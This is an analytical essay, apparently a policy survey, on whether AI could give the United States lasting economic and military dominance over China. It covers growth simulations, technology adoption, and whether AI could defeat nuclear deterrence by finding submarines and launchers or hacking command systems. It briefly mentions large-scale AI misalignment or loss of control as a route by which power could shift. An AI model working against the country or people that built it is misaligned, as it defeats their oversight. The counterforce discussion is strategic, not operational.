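| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
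| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap after 20 years, which means the leader's economy grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead disappeared, because that depends on the feedbacks. In the runs where the lead grew more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma also counts these as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still widening, but few people would call them dominance.

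Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Sytsma labels these an intelligence explosion, a broad label that includes runs in which λx is barely above zero. In 80 of the remaining runs, the main cause of the gap was the loop from income to hardware, and in the other 2 it was the loop between use and quality. The runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and the others took longer.

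Sytsma then tested two strategies a follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to turn income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules in other countries. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs where the gap would otherwise have grown that large.

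| Runs | Intervention | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λx positive | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| λx positive | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| λx negative | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| λx negative | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial delayed the gap even when it failed to prevent it. Strong denial gave the follower an extra 1.3 years on average when λx was positive and 6.9 years when λx was negative. Acting earlier helped most in the self-reinforcing runs, where strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if it began well before the fivefold mark.

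Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. That conclusion fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the others. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well across the early starting points, and force made a large difference. The figures for those runs are also uncertain, because they rest on only about 80 simulations.

It is unclear how much of this China could do to the United States. Controls on advanced chips are mainly an American tool. China's restrictions on mineral exports give it some leverage, but it has no comparable control over the design of AI chips. The results for denial may therefore be a better guide to what Washington could do if China led than to what Beijing could do if the United States led.

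### Why these shares are not probabilities

Half the runs ended in a hundredfold gap, but most of the divergence follows from the range chosen for λx, so the result doesn't mean that such a gap has a 50 percent chance of happening. Sytsma drew each value independently, with every number in its range equally likely. Since λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, about 62.5 percent of the draws are positive, and in this model every positive λx makes a lead grow.

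The simulations are useful for showing which assumptions matter, and λx matters most by far. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx reached the hundredfold mark, compared with about 5 percent of the others. If λx had a 20 percent chance of being positive instead of 62.5 percent, and everything else stayed the same, the share of all runs reaching that mark would fall from 51 percent to about 20 percent.

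Lowering α to 0.1 changes the share of runs with a decisive economic advantage by less than a percentage point. Changing how followers catch up would affect the results more. Sytsma notes that if a larger gap made copying more rewarding, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

Another assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. An appendix relaxes it by combining the two kinds of labour as

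effective labour per person = (1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε)

where a is the amount of AI labour per person, η is its productivity relative to a human's, and ε depends on how easily one replaces the other. Perfect replacement means that ε is 1. Suppose AI already supplies nine times as much labour as people do. A 10 percent increase in AI then adds about 9 percent to effective labour if ε is 1, but 7.5 percent if ε is 0.5. Sytsma concludes that imperfect replacement changes the speed of divergence without ruling it out.

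That conclusion depends on AI being a reasonably good substitute for people. If some essential work still requires people, the model's substitution parameter, ε, is negative, and effective labour can't exceed a fixed ceiling however much AI the leader adds. A technology gap could still grow, but deploying more AI would soon stop raising income. Evidence that companies were running whole factories, clinics and construction sites without human labour limiting output would make the model's extreme results more believable.

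Sytsma also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators intend. If AI were unreliable, countries would use it less and learn less from using it. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, β would have to fall from 0.9 to below 0.2 before the lead stopped growing, so occasional failures would not stop it. A serious loss of control could, but the model does not include AI that works against the country that built it.

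### Could the United States outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth then gets faster as the economy gets larger. Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

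where Y₀ is the starting size of the economy and k sets the pace. Take a leader of size 1 and a follower of size 0.5. When k × t reaches 0.9, the leader has grown to 10 and the follower to 0.9, so a twofold lead has become elevenfold. Under ordinary growth at equal rates it would have stayed twofold. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If all other countries trade with one another, they act as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to pull away from them. Forethought puts the American share at about 25 percent. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. This estimate makes sense only if American output grows eightfold relative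 to the rest of the world's, since multiplying the share itself by eight would give 200 percent. Starting from the IMF's figure of 14.6 percent at purchasing power parity, the same rise would take the United States to about 58 percent, which is still over half but by a much smaller margin.

A country that cut itself off would also lose essential suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But Davidson thinks a leading country might accept even a temporary fall in output to a third of its previous level if its economy would soon be doubling every year.

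He finds copying the most serious objection. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales to friendly countries, making Americans poorer in the short run. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would fall sharply once AI replaced the human researchers who know the secrets. That might protect the research, but buyers could still take robots apart to copy them.

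Davidson and Sytsma agree that whether a short lead grows into lasting dominance depends on whether the leader advances faster than others can copy it. In Sytsma's model, a lead can grow even while rivals copy freely, if the feedbacks are strong enough. But Davidson thinks the leader would probably need a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, and he doubts that the United States would make one against other democracies. His view fits the present evidence better, since Chinese developers have kept up despite American restrictions.

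Neither argument shows that wealth would bring control. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage would not necessarily let a country compel others, and a much poorer China could still have nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow their rivals is for them to keep AI from authoritarian countries. The United States would have to share the resulting dominance with the countries that supply its chips, machines and factories.

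## Turning AI capability into economic and military strength

Even the best AI model makes a country richer or harder to defeat only when people put it to work, and with earlier technologies that took decades. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview published by the American research group EIG, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes how factories switched to electricity. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts, and they gained little productivity. The larger gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine ran on its own power.

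A systemic shift of the kind Mitre describes would benefit good adopters more than inventors, because the country that invents a technology may not be the fastest to reorganise around it.

### Ding's theory and its rival

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues against what he calls the leading-sector theory. According to this theory, a country rises by entering the newest industries first and dominating them, and the profits from its near-monopoly fund its wider power. Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book for the IMF, credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory.

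Ding argues that general-purpose technologies work differently. They keep improving, have uses in most industries, and become much more valuable once people invent other things to go with them. No country can monopolise such a broad field, so the advantage goes to whichever country spreads the technology through its whole economy. Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". In his view, spreading the technology depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", the schools, courses and professional bodies that turn a new technique into something an average engineer can do.

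The two theories lead to opposite policies. A government that accepts the leading-sector theory will try to stop its discoveries from leaking abroad. Ding would rather the government train more engineers and keep admitting foreign students, including Chinese ones.

### Three industrial revolutions and a statistical test

Ding compares the two theories across three periods. In the first industrial revolution, France produced many of the major breakthroughs, but Britain had far more people who understood applied mechanics, partly because mechanics' institutes taught it in evening lectures. Machinery therefore spread through more of the British economy.

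Between 1870 and 1913 Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained a wider base of mechanical engineers to apply them.

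Japan is the most useful case because the theories disagree about it most clearly. By the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and Japan's productivity, once about 30 percent of the American level, came within 5 percent of it. The leading-sector theory implies that Japan should then have taken the lead. It did not, and Ding attributes this to computers spreading much further through American services. Japan's education ministry also controlled the teaching of software engineering, while American universities could adapt their own courses.

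Ding also looked beyond the great powers and found that countries' training in software engineering correlated with how widely they had adopted computers. This supports the theory's claim that skills lead to adoption. The claim that adoption leads to national power still rests on a handful of historical cases, which is weak evidence for a forecast about AI.

Five scholars debated Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). David Kang thinks Japan failed to catch up with America for simpler reasons than Ding gives. Japan had too few people, and its governments avoided economic reform. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to have an equally large economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. At its peak, Japan had 71 percent of America's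 total output and about 85 percent of its output per person. China's economy is about 65 percent as large as America's, and it is further behind in efficiency.

That reply depends on market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is already about a third larger than America's, even though its output per person is only about a third of the American level. Kang's objection does weaken Japan as a precedent, because a country of China's size can match American output without becoming as efficient.

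Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until long afterwards. This problem is less serious for AI, which already shows one sign of being general-purpose. Ding points out that patents citing machine-learning inventions come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of training work. Effective training took the form of evening lectures in one century and computer science degrees in another, so the right institutions are easy to identify once the winner is known. Ding considers the United States better placed than China to spread AI, and he sees China's push to create AI degrees across its universities as a repeat of Japan's centralised approach. Someone else could see the same policy as the broad training his theory recommends.

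### Could AI install itself?

Ding expects AI to need several decades to change the economy, as electricity did. But unlike a steam engine, an AI agent can help a company install it. It can write the software that connects it to the company's records, explain to staff how it works and suggest a better way to organise the work. In Ding's account, ordinary engineers used to do much of this. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case for this reason.

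If agents could do most of this work, compute would replace engineers as the scarce resource. That would favour the United States, which has far more compute than China. This is probably the best argument that an American lead in models would turn into economic strength faster than history suggests.

Ding answers that people would still have to monitor the systems and reorganise their companies. Such work could limit how much AI speeds up adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that full adoption normally takes 30 years, with 20 spent on engineering and training and 10 on rebuilding plants, getting permits and changing laws. If AI makes the engineering and training ten times faster, adoption takes 12 years. Even if they took no time at all, adoption would still take 10 years. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects robots to take over physical labour too. That would shorten the remaining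 years, but someone would have to build the robots first.

The newest examples fit both views. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) describes a factory in Nanjing where the telecommunications company ZTE uses more than 80 AI agents to run its warehouse. The distance travelled to collect materials fell from over 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000. But ZTE already had automated shuttles, lifts and cranes for the agents to direct, so it had done much of the slow rebuilding beforehand. Xinhua also reports that an entrepreneur in Hangzhou with no experience of cross-border online trade used about 80 agents to set up a business selling baseball caps in two months. New companies like this have nothing to reorganise, so if they take customers from older ones, AI could spread much faster than it would if existing firms had to convert.

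Xinhua is a state news agency with a strong incentive to pick successes, so these cases show what is possible rather than what is typical. In work that people do on computers, AI will probably spread faster than electricity did. In hospitals, shipyards and armies, where equipment and rules change slowly, the historical pattern is a better guide to how fast AI will spread.

### Why military inventors lose their lead

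This problem is worse for armed forces, because they rarely face a competitor until a war starts. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz applies his theory of adoption capacity to AI. He argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change, including its idea of its main task and which officers it promotes.

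An innovation that is easy to adopt soon spreads to everyone and gives nobody a lasting advantage. One that requires deep reorganisation is more likely to change the ranking of powers, because the strongest military has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

Horowitz warns the United States with the example of the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so that aircraft could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Britain also had less money than the United States, so conservatism is only part of the explanation. Carriers remained hard to copy even after everyone understood their value, and the Soviet Union tried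 for decades and failed.

Horowitz saw some signs of the same conservatism in American forces. The US Navy could have developed the experimental X-47B aircraft into an armed, stealthy drone, but it chose an unmanned tanker that refuels crewed fighters. By contrast, Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, met less resistance because it threatened no important group of officers.

General-purpose technologies give first movers less of an advantage because companies everywhere have reasons to copy and sell them, and armies can then buy them. European railway companies built dense networks to carry freight, so no army could keep railways to itself. Prussia gained its advantage in the mid-19th century by being first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph, technologies its rivals also had. Stealth aircraft, which have no civilian use, have been much harder to copy.

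In 2018 Horowitz was unsure how quickly military AI would spread between countries. It would spread quickly if it came mostly from commercial software. But if the most important uses had no civilian equivalent, as might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, the first country to develop them could stay ahead for longer. Events since then suggest a mixture of the two. American forces rely on commercial models, but Anthropic has withheld some of its strongest models from general sale. A company that withholds a model can give its government an advantage in a technology that would otherwise spread, though only until a rival builds an equivalent.

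Ding and Allan Dafoe reach a similar conclusion in *Engines of power* (2023), using electricity as their main case. They find that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly and after a delay, and favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. It is unclear which country has the strongest industrial base in AI, since the United States leads in data centres and models and China leads in factories.

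### Five routes to power, and how they can fail

AI could also change which resources make a country strong. *National Power After AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, compares a major innovation to a change in the natural environment that makes some existing traits more useful and others less. Railways, for example, made a country's iron and coal more valuable. AI may likewise help authoritarian governments that already collect huge amounts of data on their citizens. If machines replace much of human mental work, a large population should matter less and chips and electricity should matter more. The United States would benefit from the greater importance of chips, and China from that of electricity.

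CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, considers what would happen if the United States or China actually built AGI. Stokes proposes five mechanisms that could change the balance of power:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the others.

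Most accounts of American dominance through AI rely on economic growth and weapons. Losing control of an AI system would probably hurt the country that built it, and AI's political effects could help or harm that country. If AI put millions of people out of work, a country might grow richer but become too divided to use its strength abroad. Because of this risk, Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.

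Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. This might sometimes be unworkable, for example because of a shortage of factories or the cost of running the best models.

Stokes describes the method as informed speculation, so the report can help check claims that conversion will succeed, but it is not evidence that conversion will fail. Anyone who predicts an American advantage should be able to name the mechanism and the task, and explain why AI would do that task more cheaply.

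### AI use in American and Chinese firms, factories and forces

China's government has concentrated on adoption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many sectors, for example through the national "AI Plus" programme, and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). It is hard to establish whether Chinese companies have adopted AI faster than American ones.

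China Daily (2025) reported that 46 percent of Chinese companies in a survey by the consulting firm Accenture were using generative AI at scale. The US Census Bureau found in August 2025 that just under 10 percent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. These figures are not directly comparable, because Accenture surveyed a little over 160 companies in seven sectors, while the Census Bureau's survey includes small shops and restaurants. The surveys also define AI use differently.

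In a fairer comparison, Accenture found that 53 percent of the Chinese companies used AI to connect several business processes, 11 percentage points above the global average. That moderate lead doesn't show that Chinese companies are ahead of American ones.

Use is also a poor measure of benefit. China Daily noted that only 9 percent of the Chinese companies had achieved significant improvements in productivity, revenue and profit from AI, so at most about one in five of those using generative AI at scale had gained much. Deloitte and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) also found uneven results among more than 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, although most planned to spend more on AI over the next three years. Ding's theory predicts adoption without much gain in the early years of a general-purpose technology.

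The two countries' AI industries specialise in different things. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study of companies that develop AI. In both countries, only about a fifth of the companies build foundation models, the general models that other products rely on. American developers are more concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. Because the study covers developers, it shows which AI products are on offer but not how much customers use them.

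China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000, according to Chivvis and Kahl (2025), in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*. China has a much bigger manufacturing sector, but it still installed nearly five times as many robots per dollar of manufacturing output. Many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements, so these figures measure how automated Chinese factories are becoming more than how much they use AI now. That automation will make AI easier to add later.

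There are no comparable public figures for armed forces. American forces and Chinese security agencies are known to use commercial models, but that doesn't show how many ordinary units use AI or how well they use it. Ding reports in *Research*, a summary of his academic work, that by his measure China lags significantly behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between the civilian and military sectors. Many American officials believe instead that China has a decisive advantage in combining civilian and military technology. Even an overall figure for military AI use could mislead, because much of the Pentagon's work is office work, and an army can use AI widely for paperwork without becoming better at fighting.

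### Asymmetric bipolarity

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, expects the United States and China to lead in different parts of AI. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he calls the most plausible outcome "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would still have the best models and would sell AI services to the world, while Chinese companies would lead in putting AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. Kahl told Chivvis that this would be an accelerated version of the present, in which the United States dominates global services such as finance and China dominates industry.

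China's factories and robots support this forecast, as does its shrinking workforce, which gives its leaders a reason to want more robots. Kahl also thinks Americans will find it harder to accept machines replacing workers. Factories that use AI generate data for improving it. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), warns that China can collect this data without the most advanced chips, so even successful chip controls might not stop it from doing so. RAND's economic model has a similar feedback between use and quality, but in this case the feedback would favour China.

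The forecast also has weaknesses. China's robot industry could resemble Japan's consumer electronics industry, which was impressive while other parts of the economy lagged behind. Manufacturing is only about a quarter of Chinese output, and services are more than half. If AI raises productivity mainly in offices, laboratories and hospitals, America's specialisation would be worth more economically.

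China's lead in physical AI is also less mature than the robot figures imply. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that neither China nor the West had built fully autonomous machines able to act on a continuously updated understanding of their surroundings. *Embodied AI* (Sobolik) argues that the United States can still win this contest, and notes that fewer than 30 percent of the humanoid robots in an April 2025 half-marathon in Beijing finished. A race is an odd test of usefulness, and robots have had a year and a half to improve since, but it still looks possible for the United States to catch up.

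The biggest doubt is whether the split would last. Better models could make American robots more capable, or industrial data could improve Chinese models, and either might let one country lead in both. Policy also helped create the split. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on deployment largely to US export controls. With more chips, Chinese companies might compete harder at the frontier without giving up their position in factories.

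If Kahl is right, the United States would gain in some fields and lose ground in others, which is hard to reconcile with lasting primacy. Which country's advantages mattered more would depend on the contest. Better models would probably matter more in finance, software and espionage, but China's advantages could matter more in a long war that used up missiles and drones quickly. Other countries might also do well. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* cautions that the two leaders in frontier models will not necessarily get the largest economic benefits.

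### Indicators to watch

| Indicator | Would support the American claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, especially in services | American growth rises well above China's for several years | China's rises as much, or American growth stays flat for a decade |
| Companies with measurable gains from AI, in one survey covering both countries | A clearly higher share in the United States | A clearly higher share in China |
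| Time from a model's release to routine use in large companies | Falls to a few months in the United States | Stays at several years, or falls faster in China |
| Robots that handle unfamiliar tasks without help | American factories install them in large numbers | Chinese factories do so first |
| Military budgets and promotions | American forces replace some crewed systems and promote officers who specialise in AI | Trials succeed but ordinary units never get the systems |
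| Time from weapon design to mass production | Falls sharply in the United States | Designs improve but order backlogs grow |
| Public reaction to job losses | Adoption continues with broad support | Voters or unions block it in major industries |

Productivity is the most important of these indicators but also the slowest to change. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came in the following decade. A few years without faster productivity growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI had failed to strengthen the economy. Changes in military budgets and promotions should appear earlier, because a force has to make them before it can fight differently.

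Official adoption rates deserve the most suspicion. The historian Victor Seow, another contributor to the debate on Ding's book, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. China's AI Plus plan aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, which gives local officials a strong incentive to count any company that has bought an AI subscription as an adopter.

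## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The strongest version of the claim depends on whether AI can take away China's and Russia's ability to retaliate against American cities. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) argues that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) argues that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every rival's nuclear forces at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks it very unlikely.

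### How a poor country can resist a rich one

Fearon sets out his argument in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The nuclear revolution is the change that nuclear weapons brought to conflict between states. Before 1945, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could inflict the greatest harm on the enemy's people. As the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s, a country with nuclear missiles can inflict that harm without defeating those forces first. It can therefore still do so after losing on the battlefield.

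Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population. Before nuclear weapons, a country like this would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined major power. Now its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal don't change that. The Kim family has also kept its weapons despite American superiority.

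North Korea is an imperfect example because it survived for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006, with help from China and from artillery within range of Seoul. Russia is a clearer one. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues that Russian leaders care about most. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined AI's effect on deterrence in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*

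Fearon compares a war between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing the conventional fight can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on how badly each side wants to win as on who has the better army. The weaker side will usually accept a very high risk of nuclear war to prevent its own conquest, but it might not for a disputed island.

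To defeat nuclear deterrence, the United States would have to destroy its rivals' weapons before launch, block the launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods, so that none of them would have to work perfectly.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where water blocks radar and background noise drowns out their engines. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another.

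AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from instruments such as sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that picks up the slight wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is the most detailed recent argument that this could work. It proposes large fleets of satellites carrying radar and lasers. The lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow it.

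*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the researchers say that nobody can soundly project how much AI will speed up science. Sensors also need trials at sea, and faster thinking only partly shortens those.

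The defender's navy can respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its submarines close to home, where it can protect them and remove foreign equipment. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could even put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. In a study cited by Winter-Levy, Tom Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

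The Cold War showed that a major power can leave part of its nuclear force vulnerable for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though the United States never came close to being able to destroy all of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

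Better sensing could also hurt the United States, which relies heavily on submarines for its own second strike. If the technology spread to China within a year or two, as other AI capabilities have, the United States would lose its advantage and both countries' second-strike forces would be vulnerable.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. A truck is harder to hit the farther it could have gone since someone last saw it. At 60 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI analysed satellite images fast enough to cut that time to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 28 square kilometres, a hundredth of the size. Winter-Levy says that most published models assume the attacker covers the whole search area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area would take far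 fewer warheads to cover.

The same arithmetic helps the defender, because a truck that goes twice as fast can reach four times the area in a given time. Crews can also put nets over roads, move under cloud or at night, and build dummy trucks. In a crisis, their government could attack the satellites. Most of these measures are cheap, and a country doesn't need advanced AI to use them.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

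Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 launchers and has a 99 percent chance against each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent, and on average two launchers survive. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 percent against each. Smaller arsenals are much easier to eliminate, as the table shows.

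| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 82% |

Assuming that launchers survive or perish independently can make complete success look much too unlikely and failure look much too mild. If one satellite network finds all the launchers, they will tend to survive or perish together. Suppose the network finds all 200 launchers 95 percent of the time, but in the other 5 percent the defender has a trick that hides a fifth of them. Each launcher still faces a 99 percent chance of destruction on average, but the chance of destroying all 200 is 95 percent, compared with 13 percent under independence. When the attack fails, 40 launchers survive.

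The first explosions could also warn the remaining crews, who might move or fire before the attacker reached them. The attacker would then be less likely to destroy the last launcher than the first.

An attacker can't easily find out which of these cases it faces, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Fearon sees no way for even AGI to estimate the chance of success reliably when thousands of steps have to work the first time. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's weapons are. The president would have to trust that claim enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

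### What more data and computing can't settle

The hope that AI will find everything depends on combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that this will fail against a determined defender, however powerful the computers are. Lin explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

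First, the data may be false. To interpret doubtful reports, an analyst needs a theory of which ones to ignore, and that theory has to come from outside the reports. If a dummy truck looks the same as a real launcher to every available sensor, more images won't help the analyst tell them apart.

The second is computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem needs as it gets larger. If each of 200 suspicious vehicles could be either a launcher or a decoy, there are 2^200 possible combinations, or about 10^60. A good algorithm doesn't need to check them all, but Geist argues that in the worst cases, each new piece of data increases the work faster than anyone can add computers. The calculation could then take centuries, which is too long to be useful for planning an attack.

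Lin, who admires the book, gives two reasons why the task may not be hopeless. The mathematical result covers the worst case, and real situations may be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less computing than an exact one. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that such arguments ignore extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Many standard results about hard problems also rest on unproved conjectures, so better algorithms could weaken them.

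Approximate solutions are less useful here than in most tasks, because a nearly perfect plan may still miss two launchers. Even so, Geist's argument about complexity is weaker than his argument about false data, which would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power.

In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon draw on complexity and the laws of physics to look for limits that would hold for any machine. Fearon uses their work to answer people who assume AGI has whatever power their argument needs. He adds limits from chance and missing information. If a general chooses a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. AI also can't predict whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day a year from now, because that depends on too many small, unmeasured events.

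No computer could predict a random choice, but randomness protects a weapon only if the enemy can't observe the result in time. If a missile launcher's crew chose its road by tossing a coin, for example, a satellite might still see the truck a minute later.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. Insight Turkey's review of the book describes what he calls "fog-of-war machines", systems that use AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. A defender can test its decoys against its own weapons, which it knows better than any attacker. But the defender may not know what sensors the attacker has, so it could spend years perfecting a disguise that no longer works.

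So far, those hiding nuclear forces have done better than those trying to find them. Lin recalls that when radar exposed bombers, their crews flew low and used jamming. The American general Ronald Fogleman predicted in 1996 that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That quarter century is over, and mobile launchers are still a serious problem for anyone planning a strike. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two prominent scholars claimed in 2006, before modern AI, that mutual assured destruction was ending. These earlier failures are a good reason to ask for a demonstration that superintelligence could defeat deterrence, though they don't prove that it couldn't.

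### Cutting the link between leaders and weapons

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. Nuclear command, control and communications systems detect an attack, connect leaders with their advisers and carry leaders' orders to the forces. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft.

AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat to these systems, and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to take over a rival's early-warning system. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how well AI can find software weaknesses, and an attacker could use such weaknesses to delay a warning or make officers doubt it. A short delay could matter a lot, because a missile fired from a submarine on a low path can cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and missiles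 in silos, which are easy to find, are safest if the defender can launch them before the attack arrives.

Defenders can isolate the most important equipment from outside networks (air-gapping) and use several separate systems with different software. For messages that have to travel by radio, Fearon suggests adding random codes printed on paper. If the codes are truly random and nobody reuses them, no person or AI, however intelligent, can work them out from the message alone, though a spy could still steal the paper.

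Some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Other arrangements allow retaliation even if the leaders are killed. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Perimeter system could pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

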